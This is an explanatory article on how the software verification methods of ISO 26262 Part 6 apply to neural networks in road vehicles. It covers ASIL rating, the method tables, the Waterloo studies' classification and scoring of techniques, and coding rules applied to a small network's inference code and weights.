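# Applying the software verification methods of ISO 26262 Part 6 to neural networks

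## What ISO 26262 Part 6 asks of software, and what a trained network is

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, meaning protection against harm caused by their malfunctioning. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011 and the second, which is still in force, in December 2018. Part 6 of the twelve-part standard governs product development at the software level, including how carmakers and suppliers specify, design, write and test safety-related software. For most of these activities, ISO gives a table of methods, which it recommends more strongly where a malfunction would do more harm. The methods suit programs that engineers write themselves or generate from models they have drawn. Carmakers now also use neural networks, whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers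 to data, and it is not obvious which methods still work on them.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the text of Part 6, covers hazards caused by system malfunctions. It does not cover nominal performance, meaning how well a function works when nothing in it has malfunctioned. A brake controller that computes a wrong value because of a programming error is clearly in scope, but a camera system that misses a pedestrian in fog while every component works as designed is harder to classify. ISO has since issued a separate specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024).

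No law requires carmakers to follow ISO 26262. *ISO 26262, functional safety, and ASILs*, a guide from the software test tool maker LDRA, says the industry has accepted the standard so widely that ignoring it would be a major commercial obstacle, and that carmakers usually enforce it on their suppliers. ISO confirmed the 2018 text of Part 6 in November 2024 and is developing a revision.

### From a hazard to a software requirement

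Automatic emergency braking, for example, brakes the car when its sensors report an obstacle and the driver has not reacted. The safety work starts in Part 3 of the standard, before anyone writes code, with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, from the engineering-software company Ansys, defines a hazardous event as a hazard combined with an operational situation. For emergency braking, one hazardous event is the car braking at full force for no reason on a motorway while another car follows close behind.

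The team rates each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with uncertain survival, or death).
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Exposure is the probability of being in the situation and does not include the probability of the malfunction. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022), a handbook that reprints much of the standard, defines it correctly, but Parasoft's *ISO 26262 Software Compliance in the Automotive Industry*, another tool maker's guide, describes it as the probability that the failure would occur. The team takes the malfunction as given and rates what would follow from it, so the rating contains no estimate of how often the software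 will fail. The team also may not count safety measures that it plans to build into the system.

The three ratings together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a risk class from A (lowest) to D (highest) that sets how rigorous development must be. An event with a zero on any scale needs no ASIL. For other events, Part 3 provides a grid that is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM (quality management), meaning ordinary quality processes are enough. Suppose the team rates the motorway event S3 because a rear-end collision at that speed can kill, E4 because cars often drive with traffic close behind, and C3 because the following driver has almost no time to react. The sum is 10, so the event is ASIL D. If the team had judged close following to be less common and chosen E3, the event would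 be ASIL C, which would change how much evidence the developers must produce in all later work.

The team derives a safety goal from the event. A safety goal is a top-level requirement on the vehicle, such as "the car must not brake at full force unless a collision is imminent", and it inherits the event's ASIL. Engineers then look for causes that could violate the goal, often with a fault tree. Functional safety requirements (Part 3) state what the system must do about those causes, and technical safety requirements (Part 4) assign that work to particular elements of the system. Engineers split the technical requirements into hardware safety requirements (Part 5) and software safety requirements (Part 6). Each requirement inherits the ASIL of the one above it, except under decomposition, where the team gives redundant requirements to sufficiently independent elements and each element may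 then carry a lower ASIL.

Ansys works through an emergency braking system of this kind, and its software requirements, at the end of the chain, show how precise a requirement can be. The software must keep a list of up to five tracks, which are objects the radar is following. It must add a track when a new cluster of radar points matches no existing one. A cluster matches a track if their centres are at most a fixed distance apart. An engineer can take any two centres and work out from this requirement alone what the program should do.

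### Down the V and up again

ISO uses the V-model as the reference sequence of phases for Part 6, starting with software safety requirements. The left arm of the V goes down through design, and the right arm goes back up through verification. Each stage on the right checks work done on the left.

For the braking function, the developers first write the software safety requirements (clause 6 of Part 6) and then design the architecture (clause 7). In Ansys' example, they divide the function into a radar tracker and a braking controller, and divide the tracker again into components for clustering, prediction and estimation. The smallest pieces of the architecture that a tester can run alone are software units. One unit might only compare one radar cluster with one track. The developers design and code each unit under clause 8.

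The first step is unit verification (clause 9), in which colleagues read the code, tools analyse it, and testers feed it centres just inside and just outside the matching distance. In software integration (clause 10), the team joins the units and checks, for instance, that the tracker passes the right track to the controller. Under clause 11, testers run the complete embedded software in its target environment, on a test rig with the real control unit and, especially at the higher ASILs, in a vehicle. Part 4 then applies again, with tests of the whole system and validation of the safety goals.

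On the right arm of the V, ISO 26262 requires evidence that the software fulfils its requirements and that it contains "neither undesired functionalities nor undesired properties regarding functional safety". Tests derived from the requirements can show that the requirements are met, but they will not necessarily find behaviour that nobody asked for. Reviews and code coverage matter largely for that reason.

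The V-model is a reference, and LDRA notes that ISO does not mandate it. Part 6 allows agile development as long as developers do not use it to omit safety measures or their documentation.

### The method tables and how to read them

The 2018 edition of Part 6 has fifteen method tables. Ansys and Synopsys, which sells code-analysis tools, between them reprint the rows of most of these tables.

| Table | Subject | Methods | Purpose |
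|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Modelling and coding guidelines | 9 | Keep code simple, strongly typed and readable |
| 2 | Notations for architectural design | 4 | Describe the architecture clearly |
| 3 | Principles for architectural design | 9 | Keep components small, separate and well scheduled |
| 4 | Verification of the architecture | 8 | Find design errors early |
| 5 | Notations for unit design | 4 | Describe each unit well enough to build it |
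| 6 | Principles for unit design and implementation | 10 | Exclude error-prone constructs such as recursion |
| 7 | Software unit verification | 14 | Check each unit by review, analysis and test |
| 8 | Test cases for unit testing | 4 | Choose test inputs systematically |
| 9 | Structural coverage of units | 3 | Measure which statements, branches and conditions the tests exercised |
| 10 | Verification of software integration | 8 | Check that units work together |
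| 11 | Test cases for integration testing | 4 | Choose test inputs systematically |
| 12 | Structural coverage of the architecture | 2 | Measure which functions and calls the tests exercised |
| 13 | Test environments | 3 | Run the software on a rig, a network of control units and a vehicle |
| 14 | Tests of the embedded software | 2 | Test against requirements and under injected faults |
| 15 | Test cases for the embedded software | 6 | Choose test inputs, including real operating situations |

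Studies from before December 2018 use the 2011 edition, which numbers its clauses differently. For example, code inspection is in clause 8 of Part 6 in the 2011 edition and clause 9 in the 2018 edition.

Within a table, each method has one mark for each ASIL. The mark ++ means highly recommended, + means recommended, and o means that ISO makes no recommendation for or against. Five rows of Table 7 show the range:

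| Method for unit verification | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | ++ | + | o | o |
| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Requirements-based test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Fault injection test | + | + | + | ++ |

A method's mark does not always rise with the ASIL. The standard stops recommending walk-throughs, in which an author takes colleagues through the code, at ASIL C, presumably because inspection, a more formal kind of reading, does the same job better. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated property for all inputs in a stated set, gets only a plain recommendation even at ASIL D.

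The label in the leftmost column determines how binding a mark is. Under clause 4.3, entries with plain numbers (1, 2, 3) are consecutive, and all of those marked ++ or + for the relevant ASIL apply. A developer may replace one of them with a method that is not in the table, but must give a rationale for why the replacement meets the requirement. Entries with a number and a letter (1a, 1b, 1c) are alternatives. The developer applies "an appropriate combination of methods", whether or not they are in the table, and should prefer the more strongly recommended ones. The developer must also give a rationale for why the combination is sufficient. A single method can suffice if the rationale holds.

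Vendors' summaries tend to oversimplify the rule for choosing methods from the tables. Ansys reduces it to OR for lettered entries and AND for numbered ones, which is useful but not fully accurate. A single ++ method from a lettered group is not automatically enough, because the developer has to argue that the selection is sufficient. The developer may also choose methods outside the table. Under a note in clause 4.3, a rationale based on the listed methods is sufficient, but this implies no bias against unlisted methods.

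This matters for neural networks because the entries that Ansys and Synopsys reprint all carry letters. None of those rows is compulsory by itself, even if it is marked ++ at ASIL D. The developer must comply with the requirement behind the table, and the methods are ways to gain confidence in that compliance. Clause 4.2 also permits non-compliance with a requirement if someone gives a rationale for why the non-compliance is acceptable and the rationale passes an evaluation under Part 2.

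ISO 26262 already accommodates a technology that some rows of its tables do not fit. According to a footnote to Table 6, seven of the ten principles, including restricted use of pointers and no unconditional jumps, may not be applicable to graphical modelling notations. So a neural network is not automatically barred from use in a car because a listed method makes no sense for it. The developer would need another method that achieves the same thing, and an argument that an assessor accepts.

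### What a trained network is

A neural network computes its output through layers of weighted sums. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products, and in many networks passes the sum through ReLU, the function max(0, x), which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. (A unit in this sense is one weighted sum and has nothing to do with the software unit of Part 6.) The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and two internal units, h1 and h2:

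h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

Its six weights are 1 and 1 in the first line, 1 and −1 in the second, and 1 and −1 in the third. For x1 = 0.75 and x2 = 0.25, the first sum is 1 and the second is 0.5. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is y = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With the inputs swapped, the second sum is −0.5, so ReLU sets h2 to 0 and y is 1.

Here a person has chosen the weights. In a real network a program finds them by training. The developers collect examples, each of which pairs an input with the output they want, and define a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the wanted ones. A common loss is the average of the squared differences. The program then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

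new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

where η is a small step size. It repeats this over the examples many times.

One training step on the small network shows how this works. Suppose the last weight is −0.9 instead of −1, and a training example has the target output 0.5 at x1 = 0.75, x2 = 0.25. The network gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is 0.05 too high. The slope of the squared error with respect to the last weight is 2 × 0.05 × h2 = 0.05. With η = 0.5, and the other weights held fixed for simplicity, the new weight is −0.9 − 0.025 = −0.925, and the output falls to 0.5375. Further steps bring it closer to 0.5. No one states a rule for what y should be, and the examples specify it only at the points they cover. For inputs between or beyond the examples, the output is whatever the fitted weights give.

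When the developers are satisfied, they freeze the weights and put them in the vehicle. At least three things could be considered the trained network's software.

Training code adjusts the network's weights and runs on the developers' computers, never in the car. Under ISO 26262 it most resembles a software tool, which Part 8 covers. The confidence Part 8 requires in a tool depends on whether a malfunction could introduce an error and whether anyone would notice. For example, Ansys puts a code generator whose output nobody verifies in the most demanding class. A training program seems to belong there too, since nobody can check its weights by reading them.

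Inference code is the ordinary program in the vehicle that multiplies inputs by weights and computes the output. For the two-unit network it needs only a few lines:

```
for j = 1 to 2:
    s = W[j][1]*x[1] + W[j][2]*x[2]
    h[j] = max(0, s)
y = v[1]*h[1] + v[2]*h[2]
```

W and v hold the six weights. The code would look much the same for any network of this shape, whatever its purpose. An engineer can review, analyse and test it like other embedded code.

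The weights are the third candidate, and they determine most of the network's behaviour. If the last weight of the example changes from −1 to 1, the output at x1 = 0.75, x2 = 0.25 goes from 0.5 to 1.5, with no change to the inference code. The closest equivalent in Part 6 is calibration data, which Annex C covers. These values alter what a program does, but developers set them separately from it and must show that they fulfil the requirements at the required ASIL. However, an engineer can usually say what one calibration value is for, whereas few could explain one weight in a network that may have hundreds of millions of them (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018, *Safely Entering the Deep*).

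Borg and colleagues reviewed the research on verifying machine learning and held workshops with automotive experts in Sweden. They concluded that the standard, then in its 2011 edition, "largely contravenes the nature" of deep neural networks, and that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply to them. This is hard to dispute for the weights, since nobody can review hundreds of millions of numbers for correctness as they would a page of code. But the conclusion is too broad to cover everything that goes into the car, because the inference code is still an ordinary program. Anyone judging a method has to specify which of the three the judgment concerns. The methods also have to be judged one by one, as researchers at the University of Waterloo set out to do in 2017 and 2018.

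Each group of methods may apply to a trained network unchanged, apply after some adaptation, or fail. Where a group fails, the developer must still meet the objective behind its table, and another method may or may not be able to meet it.

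## The University of Waterloo's method-by-method assessment

Two studies from the University of Waterloo in Canada, from 2017 and 2018, review the methods of Part 6 to determine which still work on a machine-learned component. Both use the 2011 edition of the standard. One of their main concerns comes from an older paper by German safety engineers about driver assistance systems that observe the traffic around the car.

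### Why perception has no full specification

*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Robert Bosch, examines functions that rely on radar, cameras or ultrasound. It starts with how engineers turn a safety goal into a specification, which requires a model of the world. An airbag must open in an accident, for example, but no sensor measures accidents, so engineers use a certain acceleration in a certain direction as a sign of one. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a pothole caused the same acceleration, the airbag opened and an accident followed. The software had met its specification, but the model behind the specification was at fault because it did not distinguish a pothole from an accident.

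Spanfelner and colleagues call such a model oversimplified. It is still complete because it gives a reaction for every possible acceleration. Engineers can also study it in advance and estimate how much harm the simplification may do.

Recognising objects is harder because nobody can describe every object a camera may see. Engineers instead collect samples, label them, and tune a general-purpose function until it handles the samples well. The paper calls this kind of model underspecified and names machine learning as one way to complete it. But good results on the samples do not prove that the completed model is right. For example, a straight line can pass close to a few points on a sine wave, but no choice of slope will make it follow the wave elsewhere. Even thousands of hours of labelled driving video cover only a very small part of all driving situations.

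This weakens the right arm of the V-model, because the samples are the only specification its checks can use. Tests can still show that programmers implemented the general-purpose function and the learning algorithm correctly. Spanfelner and colleagues say code coverage criteria would require testing every neuron, but this shows only that "neurons behave like neurons", not whether the car will brake for no reason. The researchers conclude that classic verification becomes largely ineffective with respect to the safety goals.

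They propose statistical validation instead. Their example is an emergency brake that uses only radar and may mistake a drink can or a gully cover for a car, because the radar does not capture height. The developers would list the factors that disturb the sensor, combine them in a test suite, measure how often the system reports objects that are not there, and use this to estimate how often the safety goal would be violated. They would compare the estimate with an accepted rate and keep monitoring the cars after release. The proposal does not give a figure for the accepted rate and initially leaves it to whoever is responsible for the system.

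The paper illustrates its argument with examples and reports no experiment. Its claims about specification depend on the task, so they apply to a hand-tuned radar classifier as much as to a neural network. They would not apply to a network trained to imitate a known formula, because the formula would be the specification.

### Sorting the techniques

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, extended the question to machine learning in general. They found five areas of the standard where a learned component needs different treatment from a programmed one: hazard identification, fault analysis, the use of training data in place of a specification, the share of the system that is learned, and the software techniques that Part 6 recommends. The study is best known for classifying these techniques one by one.

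The authors count 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to software units. They report results for these 34, assuming that developers use machine learning only inside single units and connect the units with ordinary code. The 2018 report by two of the same authors counts 83 methods because it also includes the eight topics for modelling and coding guidelines. The following table breaks down both counts and lists the number of rows in the 2018 edition of the standard.

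| Methods for | 2011 edition | 2018 edition | Table in the 2018 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding guidelines | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Architecture: notations | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Architecture: design principles | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Architecture: error detection | 6 | – | none |
| Architecture: error handling | 4 | – | none |
| Architecture: verification | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Units: notations | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Units: design principles | 10 | 10 | 6 |
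| Units: verification and testing | 8 + 5 | 14 | 7 |
| Units: test cases | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Units: structural coverage | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Integration: testing | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Integration: test cases | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Integration: structural coverage | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Embedded software: testing | 3 | 11 | 13 to 15 |
| Total | 83 | 90 | |

Salay and colleagues put each of the 34 unit-level techniques into one of three categories:

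- *Ok* means that the technique works on a learned component without change. Most of these are black-box techniques, which use only inputs and outputs, such as choosing test inputs at boundary values. Fault injection is also in this category, since a tester can break links in a network or change its weights at random.
- *Adapt* means that the technique works after some modification. A walk-through is one example, because colleagues cannot read a network as they would read code.
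- *N/A* means that the technique concerns program code and has no counterpart in a learned model. The ban on using one variable name for several purposes is an example.

About 40% of the techniques fall into the last category. The share stays about the same whether counting all 34, only those with a + or ++, or only those with a ++. A significant part of the standard is directly usable, and that part leans towards the highly recommended techniques. But most of the directly usable techniques in the highly recommended group belong to the lower ASILs, where they matter less for safety.

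The study does not explain this pattern, but it probably arises because the list of highly recommended techniques grows with the ASIL and includes more rules about code. *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018), a Swedish follow-up, reports that 27 of the 34 techniques are highly recommended at ASIL D. Initialization of variables is one of them.

Ten of the 34 techniques are design principles for writing code, such as limited use of pointers and no recursion. The 2018 report rejects all ten as biased towards imperative programming, in which a program is a sequence of commands. If the 2017 sorting treated them the same way, this one table accounts for most of the 40%, which is 13 or 14 techniques. Salay and colleagues say the bias also works against functional and logic programming, which are mature ways of writing software, so the mismatch is partly a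 flaw in the tables.

Waterloo's N/A verdict applies to the learned model. A developer who skipped Table 6 entirely because of it would leave the inference code without its usual protection.

### Two obstacles and a score

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went further by adapting the Part 6 requirements that did not fit and proposing twelve new ones. One requires the team to assess, at the start of development, whether a programmed component could do the job acceptably and, if so, to program it. Machine learning would be justified for "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" but not for "Detect obstacles within 10 meters," which engineers can specify precisely and implement with sensors and signal processing. Other new requirements cover data collection, model choice and the training procedure.

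The report explains the conflict between the standard and machine learning by two obstacles.

Spanfelner and colleagues had already raised the lack of a specification. Salay and Czarnecki add a reason why this problem will persist for perception. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and there is evidence that rules can capture such categories only in part, so people also need examples. A training set cannot replace a specification, because it is finite and may not represent the inputs that occur on the road, whereas a specification covers a possibly infinite set of cases. Training does not count as verification either. The trained model is correct on its training data by construction, as far as the model type and the learning algorithm allow, so checking it against the same data proves little. Salay and Czarnecki propose using partial specifications in place of complete ones.

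Non-interpretability means that people cannot read what a model has learned, and it varies with the type of model. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked probabilities. In one built for weather forecasting, each node stands for something a person would recognise, such as the type of precipitation. The internal units of a neural network usually have no such meaning, which rules out ordinary inspection and walk-through. The authors think it also hampers formal verification and static analysis, since someone has to understand the implementation to interpret the results.

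To measure the damage, the report scores the share of methods that remain usable when one obstacle is present and the other is not. For a given type of method and a given ASIL a, the score is

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where both sums run over all methods m of that type. R(m, a) is the strength of the recommendation, 1 for + and 2 for ++. A method marked o therefore adds nothing. C(m) is 1 if the method is still applicable under the condition and 0 if it is not. The authors compute S for each of the four ASILs and average the results:

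| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, non-interpretable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Verification here means reviews, analyses and proofs. The scores barely differ between ASILs, with standard deviations of at most 0.03.

Without a specification, about half of both the verification and the testing methods remain usable. Some reviews are still possible because reviewers already know what a pedestrian looks like and would notice bad logic in a readable classifier. Without interpretability, almost all testing methods remain usable, since a tester needs only inputs and expected outputs, but three quarters of the verification methods become unusable. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that ISO 26262's approach can work for machine learning only if developers address both obstacles.

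A network that recognises pedestrians faces both obstacles at once, a case the table does not cover. Limits can still be calculated from the published scores, if one assumes that a method remains usable under both obstacles only when it remains usable under each separately. The combined score for verification is then at most 0.26 and could be zero. For testing it is between 0.49 and 0.52, because the two losses can overlap by no more than 0.03. The testing methods therefore remain about as usable under both obstacles as under a missing specification alone, while the reviews and analyses may all become unusable.

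### The score worked by hand

The example below repeats the calculation at ASIL D for the eight methods that the 2011 edition lists for verifying unit design and implementation. These methods are in Table 7 of the 2018 edition. The example covers the case where a specification exists but nobody can interpret the network.

This is an illustration, because Salay and Czarnecki do not print the value of C they gave each method. The values here follow their report's comments on individual methods where these are clear enough. The marks for control flow, data flow and semantic code analysis are assumptions.

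| Method | Mark at ASIL D | R | C | C × R | Reason for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | o | 0 | 0 | 0 | People must read the model |
| Inspection | ++ | 2 | 0 | 0 | People must read the model |
| Semi-formal verification | ++ | 2 | 1 | 2 | A program can search for inputs that give wrong outputs |
| Formal verification | + | 1 | 1 | 1 | A proof does not require anyone to read the weights |
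| Control flow analysis | ++ | 2 | 0 | 0 | Specific to code |
| Data flow analysis | ++ | 2 | 0 | 0 | Specific to code |
| Static code analysis | ++ | 2 | 0 | 0 | People must understand the model to interpret the findings |
| Semantic code analysis | + | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tools can analyse an equivalent translation of the model |
| Sum | | 12 | | 4 | |

The score is 4/12, or 0.33. At one point the report suggests that formal verification also gets a zero because someone must interpret its results, which would lower the score to 3/12, or 0.25. That is close to the published 0.26, but the published score presumably also includes the methods for verifying the architecture, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

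### Problems with counting methods

The score depends on how a tool is classified, even when the evidence about the network is the same. Salay and Czarnecki mention an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, which researchers have used to check properties of neural networks. Their report classifies it as static code analysis. But the report also describes formal verification as proving that a partial specification follows from the content of the trained model, and the solver does this for the properties it checks. In the example above, counting the solver as formal verification earns one point and gives a score of 0.33. Counting it as static code analysis earns two points, and if formal verification then gets none, the score rises to 5/12, or 0.42. Counting it under both gives 0.50.

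The values of C are also judgements, and some changed between the 2017 sorting and the 2018 report. According to Henriksson and colleagues, the 2017 sorting lists back-to-back comparison, which runs a model and the code made from it on the same inputs, as a method that needs adapting. The 2018 report lists it as not applicable. Semi-formal notations changed from needing adaptation to being in current use. Salay and colleagues published the data behind their 2017 sorting, so others can check it row by row, but neither study describes independent raters or a measure of agreement between them.

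The formula also counts each method either in full or not at all, so it cannot represent the 2017 study's middle category of methods that work only after adaptation.

More basically, the share of surviving rows does not show whether a developer can still meet the requirement behind the table. The methods for unit verification are lettered alternatives, so the developer does not need most of the rows. Two strong methods might be enough where ten weak ones would not be. The formula gives inspection and data flow analysis two points each at ASIL D, although losing a careful human review is probably worse than losing one of several automatic analyses. Scoring ++ as 2 and + as 1 is also a convention, not based on measurements of how many faults each method finds.

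The two headline results also measure different things. The 40% in the 2017 study comes from sorting unit-level techniques, including coding rules, without weighting them. The 2018 scores leave out the coding rules and weight the verification and testing methods by their marks. It would be a mistake to read both results as the share of ISO 26262 that fails. The counts are most useful for showing where the problems are, mainly in reviews and coding rules. The 0.26 is more reliable as a sign of a large loss than as an exact figure.

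### Stating methods by their intent

Salay and colleagues suggest that ISO should describe techniques by their intent and maturity rather than their specific details. For example, the ban on reusing variable names exists to prevent confusion that could hide bugs. The standard could instead ask for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques, and neural network developers could use whatever serves that purpose for a learned model. The proposal would also open the tables to other programming styles.

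ISO 26262 already does part of this. The 2011 requirement above the table of design principles lists eight properties that the principles should achieve, including correct data flow, simplicity, readability, robustness and testability. Salay and Czarnecki find all eight relevant to machine learning, even though the ten principles in the table apply poorly. The standard also lets developers choose methods outside a table if they give a rationale.

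Rewriting the tables would not by itself supply the missing techniques. The word "accepted" assumes a consensus, and the 2018 report says that most good practices for machine learning have not yet been agreed on or written down. A requirement for accepted techniques would be hard to satisfy where none exist. It would also shift work to the assessor, because a tool can quickly check that a program has no recursion, but whether a visualisation makes a network clearer is a matter of opinion. There is a case for keeping the specific rows for inference code and stating the intent for the weights, though Salay and colleagues do not make that split.

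### What later studies added

Henriksson and colleagues put the Waterloo list to two experts in functional safety. They limited it to techniques that are highly recommended at ASIL D and sent it to the experts with the Waterloo comments. The experts answered in writing, and the researchers then interviewed them separately, for 48 and 30 minutes. Of the 27 highly recommended techniques at unit level, seven needed adapting according to the Waterloo sorting. The interviews produced these suggestions:

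| Method | Suggested adaptation |
|---|---|
| Semi-formal notations | Apply them to the training phase |
| Inspection | Inspect the training tools and the design of the network |
| Semi-formal verification | Apply it to the training phase |
| Static code analysis | Current tools cover it |
| Back-to-back comparison test | Add requirements on test cases and sensitivity |
| Branch coverage | Current tools cover it |
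| MC/DC | Current tools cover it |

More broadly, the experts agreed that requirements should move from the finished network to its training and the design of its architecture, and that developers should test how sensitive the output is to small disturbances of the input. They also agreed that test cases need more careful design, including ways to detect when a model is uncertain or operating outside the domain of its training data.

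Some of the answers probably refer to the inference code. Current tools can measure branch coverage of the code that runs a network, but Henriksson and colleagues also call full branch coverage of a neural network irrelevant. These statements are consistent if the first concerns the program and the second concerns the learned behaviour. Henriksson and colleagues also write that most of the 27 techniques serve interpretability and so apply to units that include machine learning. Their example is initialization of variables, a design principle that Salay and Czarnecki reject for learned models. Again, the two assessments seem to concern different objects. The study used only two experts, so it can suggest ideas but cannot settle such disagreements, and Henriksson and colleagues present it as a first step.

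Serna, Diemert and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning*, started instead with techniques from machine learning research. They mapped these onto the phases of the V-model and discussed where each could help to meet the standard's requirements. For a developer who needs to replace a method that doesn't work for neural networks, this is more useful than a list of inapplicable methods. They did the survey because existing work offered individual techniques but little guidance on using them under a standard such as ISO 26262. Iyenghar (2025), in *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems*, still saw a need to extend the standard and outlined new life-cycle phases for machine learning.

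Nobody appears to have repeated the Waterloo count on the 2018 edition. The unit-level result would probably change little, since that edition has 35 rows where the 2011 edition had 34. The architectural-level result would change more, because the ten methods for detecting and handling errors no longer have tables of their own. Salay and Czarnecki found that these methods generally work as well around a learned component as around a programmed one. A new count over all the tables would therefore lose ten of the rows most favourable to neural networks, though the methods are as useful as before.

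## Coding rules, code review and static analysis applied to a network's code and weights

The two-unit network from the first section makes a short C function:

```c
float net(const float x[2])
{
    static const float W[2][2] = {{1.0F, 1.0F}, {1.0F, -1.0F}};
    static const float v[2] = {1.0F, -1.0F};
    float y = 0.0F;

    for (int j = 0; j < 2; j++) {
        float s = (W[j][0] * x[0]) + (W[j][1] * x[1]);
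        float h = (s > 0.0F) ? s : 0.0F;
        y += v[j] * h;
    }
    return y;
}
```

`x[0]` and `x[1]` are the inputs x1 and x2, and each pass of the loop computes one internal unit and adds its contribution to the output. For inputs between 0 and 1, the function returns x2 plus the smaller of x1 and x2. Suppose the developers want exactly this function. The example then has a complete specification, unlike a pedestrian detector, so anyone can tell whether an output is right.

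### Design principles and coding guidelines

Table 6 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) lists ten principles for designing and writing a software unit, all marked ++ at ASIL D. According to the standard, MISRA C, a widely used set of rules for writing safer C, covers many of these principles for that language. MathWorks, which makes code-analysis tools, pairs each principle with MISRA rules or automatic checks in its guide *Software Quality Objectives for Source Code* (2021).

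| Principle in Table 6 | Check that MathWorks proposes | The two-unit function |
|---|---|---|
| One entry and one exit point | Rule 15.5 | One return statement, at the end |
| No dynamic objects | Rule 21.3 | All memory has a fixed size |
| Initialization of variables | Search for reads of uninitialized data | Every variable starts with a value |
| No multiple use of names | Rules 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.8, 5.9 | Each name has one meaning |
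| Avoid global variables | Rules 8.7 and 8.9, list of global variables | None |
| Restricted use of pointers | Several rules, search for invalid pointers | One, read-only, for the input |
| No implicit type conversions | Rules of groups 10 and 11 | All arithmetic uses one number type |
| No hidden data flow or control flow | Rule 5.3 | Reads its input and the weights, changes nothing outside itself |
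| No unconditional jumps | Rule 15.1 | None |
| No recursions | Rule 17.2 | Never calls itself |

The function passes all ten. Larger networks would mostly pass too, because their inference code repeats the same few operations.

Table 1 lists nine topics that coding guidelines should cover. One of them, defensive implementation techniques, is marked ++ at ASIL C and D and includes checking values before using them. This function checks nothing, which is a fault. If a broken sensor delivers NaN ("not a number"), the value that floating-point arithmetic gives for an undefined result, both sums become NaN, the comparison `s > 0.0F` is false, and both units become 0. The function then returns 0, which looks like an ordinary output. A range check on the inputs would fix this.

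Low complexity is another of the topics, and MathWorks recommends cyclomatic complexity as one way to measure it. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decisions in the code plus one. The function here has two decisions, the loop and the comparison, so its complexity is 3. With a thousand internal units instead of two, it would hold 3,000 weights and its complexity would still be 3.

Salay and Czarnecki considered how the 2011 edition's eight topics would apply to the learned model itself. They found none directly relevant, but thought that low complexity, unambiguous graphical representation and naming conventions would make a model easier to read, so they preferred model types with these features. Neural networks do poorly on naming because their internal units have no names after training.

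### Reviews and analyses

Table 7 begins with three kinds of human review: walk-through, pair programming (two people writing the code together) and inspection. All three work on this function. An inspector who has the unit design can confirm that the code has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output, and should notice the missing range check.

Control flow analysis examines the order in which statements can run. Here it would show that the loop ends after two passes and that every statement can be reached. Data flow analysis follows each value from where the program writes it to where the program reads it, and here it would find no value read too early or left unused. Static code analysis, which ISO 26262 highly recommends (++) at every ASIL, searches the source code for known fault patterns and breaches of the coding rules.

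Abstract interpretation, which has its own row, computes with ranges instead of single numbers. For inputs between 0 and 1, it finds that the first sum lies between 0 and 2, the second between −1 and 1, and the output between −1 and 2. The true outputs lie between 0 and 2. The computed range is wider because the simplest form of the analysis treats the two units as if they varied independently, but it is still narrow enough to prove that no number overflows.

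### One changed weight

Changing the last weight from −1 to 1, as in the first section, makes the function return x1 plus the larger of x1 and x2.

The verdicts on Tables 1 and 6 stay the same, as do the results of control flow and data flow analysis. Abstract interpretation now gives a range of 0 to 3, still without overflow. The true outputs still lie between 0 and 2, so a check on the output range would not detect the error either. An inspector could catch it only by comparing the weight with a written record of its correct value. Someone can produce such a record for six weights by working them out by hand, but trained weights have no such record.

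Part 6 requires unit verification to give confidence that there is no unintended functionality. MathWorks tells suppliers that they need not concentrate on this in testing once they have met its requirements on run-time errors, endless loops and unreachable branches. This claim is somewhat too strong even for ordinary code, and it fails for the changed network, which has none of those faults but gives wrong answers for half of its inputs.

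Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, made the related objection that the Waterloo sorting records whether a technique can apply to a learned component, but not how well it finds the new kinds of fault that learning brings. Static analysis applies to inference code and is worth doing, but it finds faults in the code, and the fault in this example is in a number.

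### Weights as calibration data

The first section compared the weights to calibration data, which Annex C of Part 6 covers. ISO includes configurable software in the scope of Part 6, and the annex is binding, not just guidance. The matching distance in the radar tracker described earlier could be a calibration value. In a vehicle the weights would normally sit in their own block of memory, like other calibration data, and not inside the function. Treating them under Annex C would give them a legal home in the standard, and the annex makes demands that are useful for a network:

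- The data take the highest ASIL of any software safety requirement that they could violate (C.4.7).
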